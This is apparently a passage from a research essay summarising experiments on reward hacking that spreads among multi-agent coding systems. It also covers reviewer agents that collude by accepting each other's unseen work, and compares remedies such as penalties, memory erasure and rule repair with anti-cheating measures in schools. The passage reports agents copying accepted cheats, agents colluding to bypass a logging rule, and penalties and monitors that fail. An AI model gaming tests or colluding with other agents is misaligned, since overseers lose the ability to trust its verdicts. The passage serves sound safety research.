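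Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' code submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and gave agents no example to follow, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

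Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted but that an audit had later reversed the decision and penalised its author, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. Accepting a cheat shows agents that it is allowed and how to do it, and they can still see the method after it is rejected.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one of these cheats still cheated. This figure is harder to interpret because the experiment lacked a comparison group that saw no cheats, and about as many agents had cheated with an empty record in the first team experiment.

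Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the cheat had been accepted in the record. With an unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A teammate's warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. Once the cheat had been accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A similar note placed in the record, above an honest agent's code, had almost no effect.

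In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of other cheats, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied one cheat in 52 to 85% of attempts, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever copied it on its first try.

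### When honest work crowds out cheating

Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating grows as agents pass code along a chain. Suppose each agent sees k earlier submissions that passed the tests, and a small share x of them are cheats. The chance of seeing a cheat is then about kx. If an agent that sees one copies it successfully with probability θ, about kxθ of all attempts are passing cheats. If honest attempts pass with probability u, the share of cheats among the next round's passing submissions is about

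(kθ/u) × x.

Cheating therefore grows if kθ/u is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, this ratio is 0.63 when honest agents solve 80% of the tasks and 1.67 when they solve only 30%. Agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but honest solutions displace the cheats when the tasks are easy.

In the experiments, cheating usually faded along the chain on the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks it persisted in several chains. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, cheating grew after the agent that started it had left, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive from one agent to the next. Vaid's results also suggest that seeing honest teammates fail encourages agents to cheat. Among agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

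### Changing one thing at a time

A rule that nobody can satisfy while doing useful work is an extreme version of a hard task. The two agents that check each other's work face such a rule, because it requires a complete log, which never fits into their messages. Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* examines why the agents keep accepting unseen work once they have formed the habit.

Pairs of agents first played with the reward until both had accepted each other's work in two episodes. Cahyono then saved the full memory of both agents, took 15 of these histories from each of three models, 45 in all, and resumed each one several times with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents accepted each other's work without the log in the next four or five episodes.

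| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with explanation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, all memory erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

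Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the agents needed the reward to start colluding but not to continue. Even pairs that had begun with an explicit agreement did not revoke it when the reward ended.

To test whether the agents were just repeating what they had done before, Cahyono cut the histories off before the first mutual acceptance, when most verdicts were still rejections, and changed the rule to allow summaries. In 88 of 90 cases, the agents' first verdict under the new rule was to accept. Agents with a record of rejecting work stopped as soon as the rule allowed it, but agents with a record of relaxing the rule kept relaxing it after the reward ended.

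### Replacing an agent or erasing its memory

The zeros for replacing one agent are misleading because an episode counts as collusion only if both agents accept. The replacement agents always rejected, but the agents that stayed still accepted unseen work in 73%, 99% and 56% of their verdicts, in the order of the table. A strict partner had some influence, since GPT-6-Luna had accepted 88% of the time with its old partner, and Gemini 100%.

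When the reward continued, the newcomers learned to accept too. Within five episodes, collusion had returned in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When both agents were new, it had returned by then in 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs. DeepSeek pairs always colluded again, whether or not one agent was experienced. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was from a different model.

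Without a reward, the newcomers did not copy their partners, whereas Vaid's agents immediately copied a cheat that had been accepted. This is probably because the newcomers heard their partners argue for accepting but saw no sign that accepting brought any benefit. In one of Vaid's experiments, a cheating agent's endorsement in the chat also added nothing to the effect of its code.

Erasing both agents' memory ended collusion in every history, but erasing part of it often didn't, and the effect depended on the model. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when it lost the past chat, Gemini still colluded in 45% of episodes without it, and DeepSeek colluded almost as much as before whichever part it lost. Without the private notes in which they had reinterpreted the rule, agents still colluded in 66 to 100% of episodes. A developer who deletes only the notes that look incriminating may therefore do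 little to stop collusion.

Erasing memory also works only temporarily if the reward stays. When both agents started again without memory and the reward continued, mutual acceptance was back to 79% for DeepSeek over the next five episodes, but only 12% for GPT-6-Luna and 16% for Gemini.

### Why repairing the rule worked better than penalties

In the last experiment, the agents learned that the message limit no longer applied and that they could send complete logs. One agent's work then contained a planted fault in three episodes. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases, depending on the model. Agents with no memory never accepted it.

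The size of the penalty helps to explain why it worked less well. A correct verdict earned 10 points, and an agent now lost 10 for accepting without the log. If the partner's work was good, the agent scored 0 either way, because the penalty cancelled the points for accepting and rejecting counted as a wrong verdict. The choice mattered only when the work was bad, where accepting lost 10 points and rejecting earned 10. Most work was good, and the test lasted only four episodes, so an agent would rarely have seen any benefit from returning to the rule. A larger penalty might have worked better.

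Naming the violation helped a lot with GPT-6-Luna but much less with the other two models. Even this result is optimistic, because the experiment penalised every violation and a real monitor would miss some.

A complete log removes the conflict that started the problem, because an agent that reads it can both follow the rule and earn points for an accurate verdict. The colluding agents also seem to have learned a narrow exception for missing logs rather than a general habit of approving work. In a smaller set of tests with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked colluding agents whether the log had arrived. They told the truth in all 60 answers, although their partner lost 10 points when they admitted that the log had not arrived. When no messages could get through, they accepted the work only 4 of 60 times.

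However, the test of the repaired channel counted only faulty work, so an agent that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The settings also describe the delivery of the evidence as scripted, which suggests that the partner did not have to choose to send the log. Luo and colleagues' untrained agents often accepted work without a complete log even when they could send one. Making it possible to follow a rule may therefore not be enough, and a developer may also need a program that blocks approval until the evidence arrives.

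All the main results come from one game about checking code. In a small trial with database questions, telling GPT-6-Luna that the reward had stopped was enough to reduce collusion to 1 episode in 25. Cahyono also selected pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, and slower pairs might stop colluding more easily.

The agents kept a full transcript, which many real systems don't. In a test with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that remembered only their last five episodes stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, while agents with a full transcript still colluded in 72% of episodes.

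Vaid found something similar when agents moved to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

### Sanctions and procedures in schools

Changing procedures has also worked better in schools than punishment. In New York, most of the inflation ended within one exam session after the state banned re-marking, and central marking ended the rest. In the university course that Levitt and Lin studied, the professor told students that cheating was morally wrong and asked the guilty to confess. Nobody did, even after the professor threatened to bring in experts to find them. Random seating and other precautions at the final exam then ended nearly all the copying at once, without anyone having to identify the cheats.

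*Monitoring and Sanctioning Cheating at School* (Lucifora and Tonello, 2019) makes a more direct comparison, using Italian students in grades 6 and 10. Their schools had outside monitors in some years, and from September 2012 the testing agency sanctioned classes whose answers looked suspicious by lowering or withholding their scores. A monitor's presence reduced the agency's measure of cheating by about 20%. The sanctions had no significant effect on cheating in the following year's tests.

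The sanction was weak. It reached schools months after the test, relied on an imperfect statistical sign of cheating, and threatened only their reputation. It may still have had a modest effect that the study could not detect. Lucifora and Tonello estimated the effect using monitors' visits, which made a later sanction less likely, but only by about 3 percentage points.

The monitors had limits too. Absences on test day rose by about 8% in schools that expected a monitor, perhaps because some schools or families kept weaker students at home. The monitors stopped people from cheating while they were there, but a visit in one year had no detectable effect on cheating in the next. New York, by contrast, changed its marking permanently.

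If a sanction depends on detection, its effect can weaken as inflation spreads. Suppose investigators can examine 20 cases a year. With 40 cheats, each has a 50% chance of being examined, but with 400 the chance falls to 5%. A procedure such as central marking covers every script, however many teachers were inflating scores before. But changing a procedure requires the principal to know which one causes the problem, which was easier in a game where the researcher knew the cause than it will be in most real systems.

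### Remedies that schools don't have

Replacing the staff is the closest schools come to erasing a grader's memory. In New York, little of a school's inflation persisted once all its teachers had changed, so the habit seems to have depended on that group of teachers, much as the agents' habit depended on their record of past play. A developer can erase an agent's memory in seconds, but a school that replaces all its teachers loses their experience and has to find new ones.

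Erasing an agent's memory also erases the useful things it has learned, and any copy of the old record can bring the habit back. A developer would have to clear shared notes and logs too, since Vaid's agents learned to cheat from a shared file. If training has built the habit into the weights, erasing memory can't remove it, and the developer would need to retrain the model or return to an earlier version.

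Schools offer no real way to replay the same history under a different rule. Levitt and Lin came closest when they moved students out of their chosen seats, but they could not rerun the same exam with everyone back in place. In New York, researchers could only compare schools that had central marking with similar schools that did not.

A developer who finds two agents approving each other's work can save their history and try several remedies on copies of it before changing the live system. Each remedy needs several runs, because agents do not always respond in the same way. The copies should include some good work, so that a remedy that makes the agents reject everything does not appear successful.
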